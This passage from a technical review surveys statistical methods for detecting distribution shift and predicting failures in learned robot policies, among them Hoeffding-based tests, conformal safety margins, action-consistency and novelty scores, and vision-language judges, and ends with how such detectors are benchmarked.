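The robot then runs in n new environments, and its average cost there is C_S′. Both tests use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how much the average of n independent costs is likely to differ from its expected value.

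The first is a hypothesis test. It assumes that the shift is harmless and asks how likely an average cost at least as high as C_S′ would then be. Unlike the conformal p-values for camera images, this p-value describes a whole set of episodes:

p ≤ exp(−2nτ²), with τ = max(C_S′ − C̄, 0)

If the right-hand side is at or below a chosen level such as 0.05, the verdict is OOD. A mirror-image test with the lower bound C̲ can give the verdict "within distribution". If neither test succeeds, the verdict is "unknown".

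The second test computes a lower limit on how much the average cost has risen:

ΔC = C_S′ − γ − C̄, with γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n))

The term γ allows for bad luck in the new trials, and δ′ is the probability that this allowance is too small. The verdict is OOD if ΔC is above zero, with a false-alarm rate of at most δ + δ′. Again, a mirror-image calculation can give "within distribution", and any other result is "unknown".

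The reported bound is 0.1. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. If the arm fails all three grasps, the average cost is 1 and γ is 0.73, so ΔC = 1 − 0.73 − 0.1 = 0.17 and the result is OOD. The hypothesis test gives the same result, with a p-value of at most 0.008.

Milder harm takes many more trials to establish. If the arm fails 25% of its grasps, more than twice what the bound allows, the interval test needs about 72 trials and the hypothesis test about 67. With a bound of 0.14, three failures out of three would still be enough, but a failure rate of 25% would take the interval test about 134 trials. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in continuously running tests also grows as the rise in loss shrinks.

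The guarantee on false alarms limits how often harmless conditions lead to an alarm, which differs from the probability that a given alarm is false. If one deployment in 1,000 involves a harmful shift, a false-alarm rate of 5% could produce about 50 false alarms for every real one. The guaranteed false-negative rate covers only harmful shifts that the test labels "within distribution". A harmful shift labeled "unknown" doesn't count as an error, so engineers still have to decide what the robot should do when the result is "unknown".

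They can make "unknown" rarer by accepting more errors. For safety-critical uses, Farid and colleagues suggest a setting that allows up to 90% false alarms but only 10% false negatives.

### Mugs, bowls and wind

The arm's policy takes a depth image from an overhead camera and chooses where to close the gripper. A grasp succeeds if the arm lifts the object by 10 centimetres without the gripper's palm touching it. In training, the mugs stood within a square 10 centimetres wide. Farid and colleagues gradually widened this square, using sets of ten grasps. Both tests detected the shift in simulation once the square was 40 centimetres wide. On a real arm with the same policy, they detected it at 50 centimetres.

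The researchers also replaced the mugs with bowls. Both tests flagged the bowls as OOD, after four in simulation and three on the real arm. Neither test flagged new mugs like those in training.

In the other experiment, a small drone had to avoid cylindrical obstacles. Its network takes a depth image and assigns a probability to each of several recorded manoeuvres. In the main simulations, the cost is 0 until the drone comes within 50 centimetres of an obstacle, then rises towards 1 as it gets closer. The training rooms had nine obstacles. Farid and colleagues varied the number of obstacles and the gaps between them, and drew 2,000 sets of ten rooms for each setting. The tests gave almost no wrong verdicts, but often returned "unknown" when the cost was close to normal.

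The comparison used two common detectors that rely only on the network's output. One raises an alarm when the highest probability is low, and the other when the largest raw output, before conversion to probabilities, is low. In rooms with four randomly placed obstacles, the drone's average cost was 0.02 lower than in training, but the first detector flagged 100% of the sets and the second 98.6%. The new tests flagged 0.1%.

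If the goal is to detect any change in distribution, the two detectors were correct, since rooms with four obstacles do differ from rooms with nine. They also caught small harmful shifts more often than the new tests did. However, their false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 5% even in new rooms from the training distribution, which is an error whether the goal is to detect every shift or only harmful ones.

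The real drone flew ten times in each setting. The detector raised no alarm in rooms with fewer obstacles. In rooms with narrower gaps, it returned only "unknown", with a p-value of up to 0.19 and a ΔC of −0.11. These figures imply that the average cost was about 0.29 above the bound. With ten flights and δ′ = 0.04, an alarm would have required an average cost 0.40 above the bound.

A fan then produced wind of up to about 5 metres a second, and the tests raised an alarm only when the fan was at full strength. Wind does not appear in a depth image, so a detector based on the network's output could not have detected it.

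### What the test requires

The robot has to be able to measure how well it performs its task. Farid and colleagues consider this a mild assumption in robotics, because a drone can measure its distance to obstacles and an arm can check whether it is holding something. But a household robot may not notice that it put a pan in the wrong cupboard, and an agent that defends a computer network may learn of an intrusion months later or never. The measure also has to cover everything that matters. If it only records whether an arm lifts each mug, it won't show that the arm has started chipping them.

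The PAC-Bayes bound requires a particular way of training. Engineers could instead run an existing policy in fresh environments and apply Hoeffding's inequality. With 500 mugs kept out of training and δ = 0.01, the penalty would be about 0.07, half the minimum above. PAC-Bayes has the advantage of using the same mugs for both training and the guarantee.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent trials. If an arm fails three times with the same slippery bowl, the three failures provide little more evidence than one. And the guarantee covers only a single check, after a number of trials the engineers fixed in advance, but the count of three bowls came from checking after every grasp. With ten checks, the 4% allowance for bad luck could rise to as much as 40%.

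*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence bounds that hold at all times at once, so a monitor can check after every case without invalidating the bounds. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current average loss exceeds the upper bound on the original loss by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points. The method needs the true answers for at least some cases, though these may arrive late.

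One experiment used images of handwritten digits distorted in three ways: shifting the digits, blurring them, and adding zigzag lines. Only shifting consistently harmed the network, though it looks almost harmless to a person. Blur and zigzag lines were less harmful.

Their test also allows conditions to keep drifting, but in that case it tracks the average loss since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a late decline. If a model makes errors in 5% of its first 900 cases and in 25% after that, the overall error rate passes 10% only after another 300 cases. Starting a new test at every step would avoid this problem but weaken the limit on false alarms.

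The most serious objection is that the robot must fail several times before the shift can be detected, which is acceptable for dropped bowls but not for crashed drones. Farid and colleagues propose using predicted costs in future work.

Some tasks give a graded reward at every step, which can reveal a decline before an outright failure. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test that can raise an alarm in the middle of an episode. It computes a weighted sum of the rewards:

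s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where X lists the rewards, 1 is a list of ones, and Σ describes how much the reward at each step normally varies and how the steps vary together. Noisy steps generally get little weight. The alarm sounds if s is too low. To set the threshold, the method draws whole past episodes at random and strings them together, which preserves the correlations within each episode.

The weighting can determine whether a test detects a decline in performance. In a pendulum-balancing task, the reward's variance differed between time steps by a factor of up to about 100,000. When the researchers tripled the penalty for control effort, a test on the unweighted average reward never detected the decline. Their weighted tests detected it in every run, usually within a few episodes.

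The tests can fail if rewards rise slightly at the heavily weighted steps and fall elsewhere. Running them alongside standard tests largely solved this problem. With a shorter pendulum, the average reward rose but the weighted test still raised an alarm. Farid and colleagues would call this shift harmless, but Greenberg and Mannor consider the alarm useful because it can expose a small change before it grows and causes damage.

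### Predicting a failure during the episode

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a second network to predict from the camera images whether the current episode will end in failure. This network works with any existing policy. On a drone, it receives the four latest depth images 20 times a second. The drone takes about half a second to stop, so the network has to predict a crash ten images ahead. If it predicts one, the drone stops and lands.

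Because consecutive images are correlated, the researchers treat each episode as one case. The prediction for an episode is wrong if the network predicts failure at any point when the episode would have succeeded, or if it doesn't predict a failure before it happens. A PAC-Bayes bound then gives an upper limit on the share of wrong predictions.

A predictor can have a low overall error rate and still be useless. In their example, 12.5% of episodes fail, and the predictor with the fewest errors always predicts success. It is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure. They therefore derived a second bound that limits missed failures and false alarms separately, and engineers can decide how much weight to give each.

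The table shows the results for the drone and for a mug-grasping arm with a camera on its wrist. In the harder drone test, the researchers placed extra obstacles behind others, where the camera could not see them. They tested the arm with three policies of different quality.

| Task | Episodes that fail (simulation) | Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions (simulation) | Wrong predictions (real robot) |
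|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, medium policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds are close to the error rates in simulation, so they are informative as well as valid. For the best arm policy, always predicting success would be wrong 12.4% of the time, about twice as often as the trained predictor.

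On the real drone, the predictor caught all 11 episodes that would have ended in a crash, and its three errors were all false alarms. With only 11 such episodes, the true miss rate could be as high as about 24%. The arm's predictor missed two failures in 90 grasps.

The guarantee holds only if new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. If the wind picks up, the predictor may still work, but the guarantee no longer applies. Farid, Snyder and colleagues also point out that when failures are rare, it is hard to collect enough examples to learn from. A policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time would need about 100,000 episodes to produce 100 failures.

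### Predicting when a safety rule will break

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) wanted a guarantee that holds under distribution shift. They first showed that an OOD input need not be unsafe. A small network controlled the cart in CartPole, and a run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre for 20 steps. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the motion was very unlike anything in training but stayed within the safety limits. The network performed well with different masses but tended to do worse as gravity increased.

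Their monitor therefore checks a safety rule, which engineers write in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. For a car, the rule might require a distance of more than 0.3 metres from every wall over the next five steps. The monitor uses the last five states (position, speed and heading) to predict the next five. It then calculates a robustness value ρ̂, the smallest predicted distance minus the required distance. If the smallest predicted distance is 0.45 metres, ρ̂ is 0.15.

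The prediction may be too optimistic, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever ρ̂ is below a safety margin C. With a margin of 0.1 the car in the example continues, and with a margin of 0.2 the alarm sounds. The margin is a percentile of the errors in earlier predictions, at first the 90th. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting it:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + 0.005 · (0.1 − e(t))

The monitor sets its margin from the 1 − δ(t) quantile of the errors. If the latest error exceeds the margin, the monitor lowers δ by 0.0045, which tends to widen the margin. Otherwise, it raises δ by 0.0005. These changes balance when one error in ten exceeds the margin.

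This works under any shift, because the margin follows the actual errors. But the guarantee covers only the average over time. Over 200 steps, the longest run in one of the experiments, the margin is guaranteed to be sufficient at slightly under 80% of steps, and this figure approaches 90% only over much longer runs. The steps where the margin is too small can also cluster where they do the most damage, such as at sharp corners.

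A wide margin causes false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also improve the predictions. The monitor saves stretches of driving that it predicted badly, and the method groups them by similarity and trains an additional predictor for each group. During driving, the method selects the predictor whose group best matches the recent motion.

The monitor was tested on two simulated cars. One is a small car that drives along a corridor 1.5 metres wide using 21 laser distance readings. In its harder tests, five readings were missing or all of them were noisy. The other is a race car that was trained with one other vehicle on the track and tested with up to five. The table gives each monitor's recall (the share of violations it predicted) and precision.

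| Monitor | Five readings missing: recall / precision | Strong noise: recall / precision | Up to five other vehicles: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Fixed conformal margin | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Margin designed for a limited shift | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
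| Adaptive margin and extra predictors | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The full monitor missed few violations and warned of them an average of 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead, out of a maximum of five. When readings were missing, nearly all of the improvement came from the extra predictors. But these are trained on badly predicted driving under the disturbance, so the last row applies to a disturbance the car has already encountered. The row above is a better guide to a first encounter, in which the monitor missed 44% of violations. Alarms were also often wrong in heavy traffic, where even the full monitor had a precision of only 0.59.

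Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the car's exact state, the map and the position of every obstacle. The missing readings therefore affected the driving policy but not the monitor. On a real car, the same faulty sensor might affect both.

A network that estimates danger can also face unfamiliar inputs. *SEVI* (2026) examines this problem for a safety critic, a learned model that estimates risk, on tasks that include plugging in a USB connector. New objects near the socket and different cables moved the critic's internal features far from normal, raising their average distance from about 1.2 to more than 8.5. The system has separate thresholds for the estimated risk and the critic's uncertainty, so it need not rely on a low risk estimate when the critic is uncertain.

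### When a harmless shift deserves an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts because needless alarms cause delays and raise operating costs. The cart and pole example supports their view, as do the water-treatment plants where maintenance changes the readings every morning. If every change raises an alarm, engineers also learn little about which changes need attention.

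One argument for detecting every shift is that an early alarm can leave time to respond. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a robot that learns a task from human demonstrations in which the colours of the table and bowl vary slightly. A conformal martingale quickly detects these small changes. The policy does well with similar colours but fails when they differ much more. An alarm at the first small change would seem unnecessary at the time, but it could give engineers a chance to collect more data.

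The failure predictor's error bound no longer applies once the environments change, even if the robot is still performing well. A test on costs cannot detect this, and it also misses any harm that the engineers forgot to include in the cost function.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much harm the first failure does compared with a needless stop. A warehouse arm can drop a few bowls while a task-driven test gathers evidence, but an aircraft needs a warning before the first failure. A robot could use both kinds of alarm, for example by slowing down and saving data after any shift, but stopping only when its task performance or predicted safety drops. That would help most where slowing down does little harm, and less on a motorway, where an unexpectedly slow car is a hazard.

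## Monitoring robot policies learned from demonstrations

A robot arm that folds towels usually has no formula for scoring its progress as it works, because its policy learned by imitating recordings of people doing the task with the robot. A monitor has to use the camera images and the policy's computations to predict whether the attempt will fail.

Most of these policies plan in short sequences of actions, called chunks. From the latest images and joint positions, the network generates perhaps 50 future movements. The robot carries out the first five, and the network generates a new chunk from new images. Each chunk starts as random noise that the network gradually turns into a plan, so the same image can lead to different plans. If the demonstrators sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy may do either. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds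 on a network already trained on images and text. It also takes a written instruction, so one model can perform many tasks.

### Unusual inputs and failed tasks

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy on a simulated arm assembling a frame for hanging tools. The policy succeeded in 77% of runs under training conditions, and in 53% when the researchers moved the camera up by 10 centimetres partway through. If half of all runs included the camera shift, a perfect OOD detector would raise an alarm on exactly those runs. It would catch only 67% of the failures, because the rest would happen with the camera in its usual place. It would also stop 41% of the runs that would have succeeded.

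Real detectors have the same problem. In a test from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, two simulated mobile robots tried to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared image features with those from normal runs raised an alarm on every successful run.

### Novelty in the policy's features

FAIL-Detect, a method from Xu and colleagues, needs only recordings of successful runs. At each step, it computes a score from the policy's inputs or planned actions and compares that score with a threshold. Xu and colleagues tried nine scores, and a new one, logpZO, was the most consistent.

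The policy's image encoder reduces the camera images to a list of features. In one task, these and the robot's own state add up to 274 numbers. A second network f learns to map such lists from successful demonstrations to random noise with a standard normal distribution. For a new observation O, the score is

Z = O + f(O), score = ‖Z‖²

If O is familiar, Z should look like 274 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which gives a score of about 274. Unfamiliar observations should land farther from zero. As with the density scores used on camera images, an observation exactly at zero would get the best possible score.

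Random network distillation, the other strong performer, uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce its output on data from successful runs. The two outputs should differ more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so the difference serves as the score.

### A threshold that changes during the episode

A score that is normal while a gripper closes on an object may be a bad sign while the arm moves through empty space. FAIL-Detect therefore sets a separate threshold for every step. It splits the successful calibration runs into two groups and uses the first to compute the mean score μ(t) and a typical spread s(t) at each step. For each run in the second group, it finds the largest excess over the mean at any step:

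D = maxₜ (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t)

The threshold is μ(t) + h · s(t), where h is the 95th percentile of these values. Suppose h is 1.5. If the mean is 2 and the spread is 0.5 while the arm approaches an object, the threshold is 2.75. If the mean is 6 and the spread is 2 during the grasp, the threshold is 9. A constant threshold would have to be about 9 to let normal grasps pass, so it would miss a score of 5 during the approach.

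Because D is the maximum over a whole run, the conformal guarantee covers the whole run. At most 5% of new successful runs from the same source should ever cross the threshold. That limit holds only with enough calibration runs. In one of the real-robot tasks, only 12 to 18 runs determined h, so the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee was between 5% and 8%.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as placing a nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two arms, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so chance is 50%. With the best-performing score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages are somewhat optimistic,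 since an engineer would not know in advance which score will do best.

Computing logpZO took at most 0.04 seconds per step. STAC, an earlier method that samples 256 action chunks at every step, took 1.45 seconds. STAC also usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended. Much of this delay came from its constant threshold. In the nut task, where successful runs lasted 151 steps on average, STAC's average detection time was 352 steps with the constant threshold and 119 with one that changed during the episode. The changing threshold also made STAC less accurate in some other tasks.

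Tests on the real robot showed a bigger weakness. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula next to it, or replaced the white and grey cleaning towels from training with a green one. With thresholds set under normal conditions, some scores then raised false alarms on almost every successful run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but someone must first notice that the setting has changed and collect those runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that the successful runs in these changed settings, which were often slow and jittery, should perhaps count as failures, though a user who only cares that the spill is cleaned up may disagree.

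### Uncertainty about the next action

FAIL-Detect's best score uses only the policy's inputs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) added a score based on the actions the policy plans. Its detector, FIPER, samples many chunks of actions from the policy for the same observation and measures how widely they scatter.

FIPER measures this scatter with entropy, because variance is a poor measure of it. Suppose half the samples pass an obstacle 10 centimetres to the left and half 10 centimetres to the right. The policy has two clear plans, but the standard deviation is 10 centimetres. If the samples instead spread evenly over the 20 centimetres in between, many of the plans hit the obstacle, but the standard deviation is only about 6 centimetres. To compute the entropy, FIPER divides the range into bins. With eight bins, the entropy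 is 0.69 for the two clear plans and 2.08 for the even spread. FIPER sums the entropies over all steps of the chunk to get the action score.

FIPER computes the observation score using random network distillation on the policy's image features. It sums each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It therefore raises no alarm for an unfamiliar scene that the policy handles confidently, or for brief uncertainty about which action to take in a familiar scene.

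Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped block into position, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The last two tasks used real robots. The table shows the results for different threshold types and different rules for combining the scores. Detection time is a share of the maximum episode length and covers only the failures the detector caught.

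| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Band over the whole run | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Both scores are high | Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either score is high | Band over the whole run | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
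| Either score is high | Separate percentile at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

The paper's main result is the balanced accuracy of 0.78 in the third row, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. The conformal guarantee does not cover the third row's type of threshold, because if 5% of successful runs exceed the limit at each step, far more than 5% may exceed it at some point during the run. The band in the first row has the same balanced accuracy and a guarantee, but it detects failures later.

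Even there, 16% of successes caused a false alarm, although the settings allowed 1% to 10%. One reason is that many test runs were in altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also trained and calibrated on the same runs, and had only ten for each real task. For every method, they chose the window length and threshold type that did best across the test environments, so all the scores are probably a little high.

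The entropy score alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, so adding the observation score raised accuracy by only four points on average. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 0.66 on the sorting task to 0.96 on the chair task.

### Plans that contradict each other

A monitor can compare plans made at successive moments, rather than many plans made at one moment. If a policy plans 16 movements and the robot executes eight before the policy plans again, the remaining eight cover the same period as the first eight of the next plan. If the policy is working properly, these two sets of movements should be roughly the same.

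*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) on this basis. STAC samples a batch of chunks each time, measures the statistical distance between the old and new plans for the shared period, and adds up the distances over the run:

η(t) = Σ distance(old plans, new plans)

Comparing batches matters because two single samples may differ only in that one goes left and the other right. The threshold is a high percentile of the final totals of successful runs. Because the total never falls, a run that ends below the threshold never crossed it. With the 95th percentile and enough calibration runs, at most about 5% of new successful runs from the same source will therefore raise an alarm.

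In the box-closing task, STAC detected 99% of erratic failures and raised false alarms on 6% of successful runs. Unlike the detectors based on image features, it raised no alarm on most successful runs with unfamiliar boxes. In tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC detected only 44% of failures.

Because STAC adds up the distances, its score also rises with the length of the run. Suppose each step normally adds 1, successful runs last about 150 steps, and the threshold is 170. If the disagreement doubles at step 50, the alarm sounds just after step 110. If the policy does the wrong thing without any rise in disagreement and never finishes, the alarm sounds just after step 170 because the run has lasted too long. Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores did much better on tasks where failed runs lasted longer than successful ones. When they applied STAC to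 a short window on existing recordings of the T-shaped block task, its balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with over 0.90 in the original tests. The thresholds also differed, so the window may not explain the whole drop.

Sampling many chunks from a large VLA takes a lot of compute. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) avoids this with two scores that need less. The first compares only the single chunks that the policy already generates. It divides the average difference between the old and new planned positions by the range of the planned movement, because the same difference matters more in precise work. If the plans differ by 1 centimetre and the gripper is about to move 4 centimetres, the score is 0.25. If the gripper is about to move only half a centimetre, the score is 2. Strong smoothing keeps a single change of plan from causing an alarm.

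The second score is the Mahalanobis distance between features in the policy's last layer and those from its training data. Random noise at the start of each plan also affects these features, so the detector always computes them with the same noise. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is too high.

The researchers tested two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy, and on a large simulated benchmark. The consistency score did well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. The feature score was better on tasks where the policy retried the same action endlessly or fell back on default movements that did not fit the scene. The consistency score can miss endless retries because the actions may be perfectly consistent from one chunk to the next.

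Combining the scores makes sense when nobody knows how a policy will fail, but the combination can perform worse than the better score alone. In a kitchen task with π0.5, average precision was 0.99 for the consistency score, 0.62 for the feature score and 0.74 for the combination. In a drawer task with X-VLA, the corresponding figures were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91. On the simulated benchmark with X-VLA, STAC had an average precision of almost 1.00, compared with 0.94 for VLA-FAIL. VLA-FAIL detected failures faster, with a detection time of 0.18 compared with 0.31 for STAC, on a scale where a missed failure counts as 1.

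VLA-FAIL added 1.3% to 2.2% to the time each policy took to generate a chunk of actions. With 32 samples each, STAC and FIPER's entropy score were too slow to run live, so Seligmann and colleagues evaluated them on recordings. They chose a constant threshold because the drawer task varied too much in length for one that depends on the step number. VLA-FAIL has no formal guarantee, and it can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

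### Finding the moment of failure

Another approach is to train a classifier on examples of failure. Each run usually gets a single label, although a robot that drops a carrot at the end may have done everything right until then. SAFE, an earlier classifier that uses a VLA's internal features, labels every step of such a run as a failure, so its training data includes many normal steps with the wrong label.

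Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, looked for the bad moment without asking anyone to mark it. Their network gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Training compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest in a successful one:

loss = max(0, m − highest score in failure + highest score in success)

With a margin m of 1 and highest scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is 0.7. Training reduces it by raising the first score and lowering the second, so the network must learn to identify at least one step that distinguishes the failure. A second term treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and trains the network to give higher scores, on average, after that point than before it. This term is of little use alone, because the sharpest rise doesn't indicate where the failure starts until the first term has trained the network to score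 failures higher.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, September 2026) uses a few exact labels from people. It first trains a classifier on two automatic hints, the disagreement between successive chunks and the size of the planned movements. A person then marks when each of the runs the classifier is least certain about goes wrong. At most 15% of the recordings could be labelled this way.

For one policy, π0, a classifier trained only on the automatic hints had an AUROC of 0.31 for individual steps on unfamiliar tasks, much worse than chance. π0 often failed by repeating similar grasps, so its overlapping chunks agreed with each other when it was failing. With the human labels, the AUROC rose to 0.91, compared with 0.77 for SAFE. With OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping chunks, FailureSpot reached at most 0.67 and SAFE 0.68. At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot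 raised the alarm slightly before the average time at which the robot visibly went wrong. This leaves time to intervene, although some early alarms may just be badly timed.

### What each method loses on new tasks

Park and colleagues compared many of these methods on tasks seen during the detectors' training and on unseen tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy for seen tasks, then for unseen tasks.

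| Method | Signal | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 (different benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Novelty of features | 0.670 / 0.513 | 0.788 / 0.634 | 0.637 / 0.611 |
| logpZO | Novelty of features | 0.658 / 0.545 | 0.786 / 0.681 | 0.618 / 0.674 |
| FIPER's entropy score | Spread of sampled actions | 0.607 / 0.604 | 0.672 / 0.609 | 0.596 / 0.591 |
| STAC | Consistency of plans | 0.665 / 0.624 | 0.619 / 0.490 | 0.615 / 0.591 |
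| SAFE (simpler network) | Failure classifier | 0.823 / 0.775 | 0.870 / 0.801 | 0.788 / 0.641 |
| Hide-and-Seek | Failure classifier | 0.852 / 0.834 | 0.885 / 0.892 | 0.856 / 0.713 |

For OpenVLA and π0, the novelty scores performed 0.10 to 0.16 worse on unseen tasks. A new task produces new features even when the robot is doing well. The entropy score declined less but was not very accurate to begin with. The classifiers kept most of their advantage on these tasks, which suggests that some signs of failure are common to many tasks. However, both classifiers dropped by about 0.15 with π0.5 on the other benchmark. On a real arm moving cubes, SAFE fell from 0.992 to 0.797 and Hide-and-Seek from 0.966 to 0.914.

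Park and colleagues also gave the novelty methods examples of failure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from failures. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs, more than most users would accept.

Classifiers also use the features of one policy, so replacing the policy may mean collecting new failures, a drawback that the table does not show. Xu and colleagues cite a project that needed about 2,000 attempts, roughly two hours of robot time, even with a robot that could reset its own task. This is practical for a gripper and a cube, but not when a failure breaks something. STAC, FIPER and FAIL-Detect don't need failures, although they still need successful runs for calibration.

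### Slow judges and fallback plans

These scores may not flag a robot that smoothly puts a pan in the wrong cupboard. Semantic anomalies, such as a pan on a sofa, are also hard to detect because every object in the scene is familiar. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can use general knowledge about what objects are for and what an instruction means.

GPT-4o is slow, taking an average of 14 seconds to respond in the tests in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel 14 metres in that time. A fast detector therefore has to watch every frame, and the slower model can decide whether anything flagged matters. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier fast anomaly detector that uses a language model's embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text.

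Meanwhile, the robot needs a fallback plan that stays available until the answer arrives. An arm holding a cup can usually pause, but a drone has to keep a landing site within reach for the full 14 seconds, which restricts where it can fly even if the alarm turns out to be harmless.

Sentinel runs STAC and the vision-language model in parallel and stops the robot if either one raises an alarm. STAC checks for erratic movement, which can do damage quickly. The vision-language model checks a video of the run for lack of progress, which is usually less urgent. It also receives the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike.

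In the tests with consistent failures, adding the judge raised the detection rate from 44% to 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successes, but with so few runs their true combined detection rate could be well below 100%. For erratic failures in the box task, adding the judge raised the detection rate only from 99% to 100%, while false alarms rose from 6% to 13% of successes, so accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

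The judge also needed video. In the box task, GPT-4o classified every successful run as a failure when given a single image, compared with 9% when given a video.

Checking between the steps of a task avoids most of the time pressure. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia et al., 2025) trains a vision-language model to check a robot's plan before the robot starts and to compare images from before and after each step. If the model finds a fault in the plan, such as a missing step or the wrong object, the robot makes a new plan using the model's explanation as a hint. If a step has failed, the robot can retry it. This raised success rates in simulation and on a real robot.

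### How reliable the judges are

Guardian correctly classified 77% to 86% of robot actions in three sets of real recordings that were not in its training data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) tested Guardian more broadly and measured a balanced accuracy of 0.63.

FailBench contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Thirteen models received the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt, and judged whether it had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

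All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. Their training data may be the reason. For Guardian, Pacaud and colleagues created failures from real recordings by changing the written instruction or replacing the final image with the first one, and neither change produces anything much like a peg that stops just short of its hole. General ability seems to help more than this specialized training. In one family of general models, balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 for the smallest to 0.69 for the largest, so newer general models may well do better than those tested.

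The judges did well when the task only required identifying which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts made contact, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success, so a monitor built on them would miss failures. More reasoning did not help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the recording to the part of the scene that decided the outcome improved the best model by just over two percentage points.

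Monitoring a robot while it works is harder than the task in FailBench, because the judge has to assess an unfinished attempt. For assembly, a different sensor may help more than a better judge. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound or touch to failure detectors, and a force sensor in the gripper can measure contact that a camera cannot detect.

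## How detectors are tested and where tests mislead

Robots rarely fail at a known moment while every sensor is recording, so researchers usually create the abnormal conditions themselves. How they create these conditions and count alarms can affect a detector's score more than the detector's design does.

### Editing a recording or disturbing a live run

A researcher can record a normal run and corrupt the data afterwards, or introduce a fault into a running simulation so that the controller reacts to it. Mittag and colleagues use both methods in OOD-RL-Bench, a set of tests released in July 2026. Five of its nine anomalies are edits to recordings, such as adding noise to the readings or setting some to zero. The other four act on the live simulation, for example by making an engine stick.

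Some faults can only be tested realistically in a live run. If an engine on a simulated lander sticks, the lander drifts off course, the policy fires other engines to correct this, and the lander soon reaches positions it never visited in training. Changing the engine commands in a recording would leave the lander on its original path, which the changed commands could not have produced.

Edits are easier to interpret because the two recordings are identical except for the edit. But the policy never received the corrupted readings. If a real altitude sensor began to return zeros, the policy would act on them, probably badly, and the consequences might make the fault easier to detect. The edited recording omits those consequences because the lander continues as if the sensor worked.

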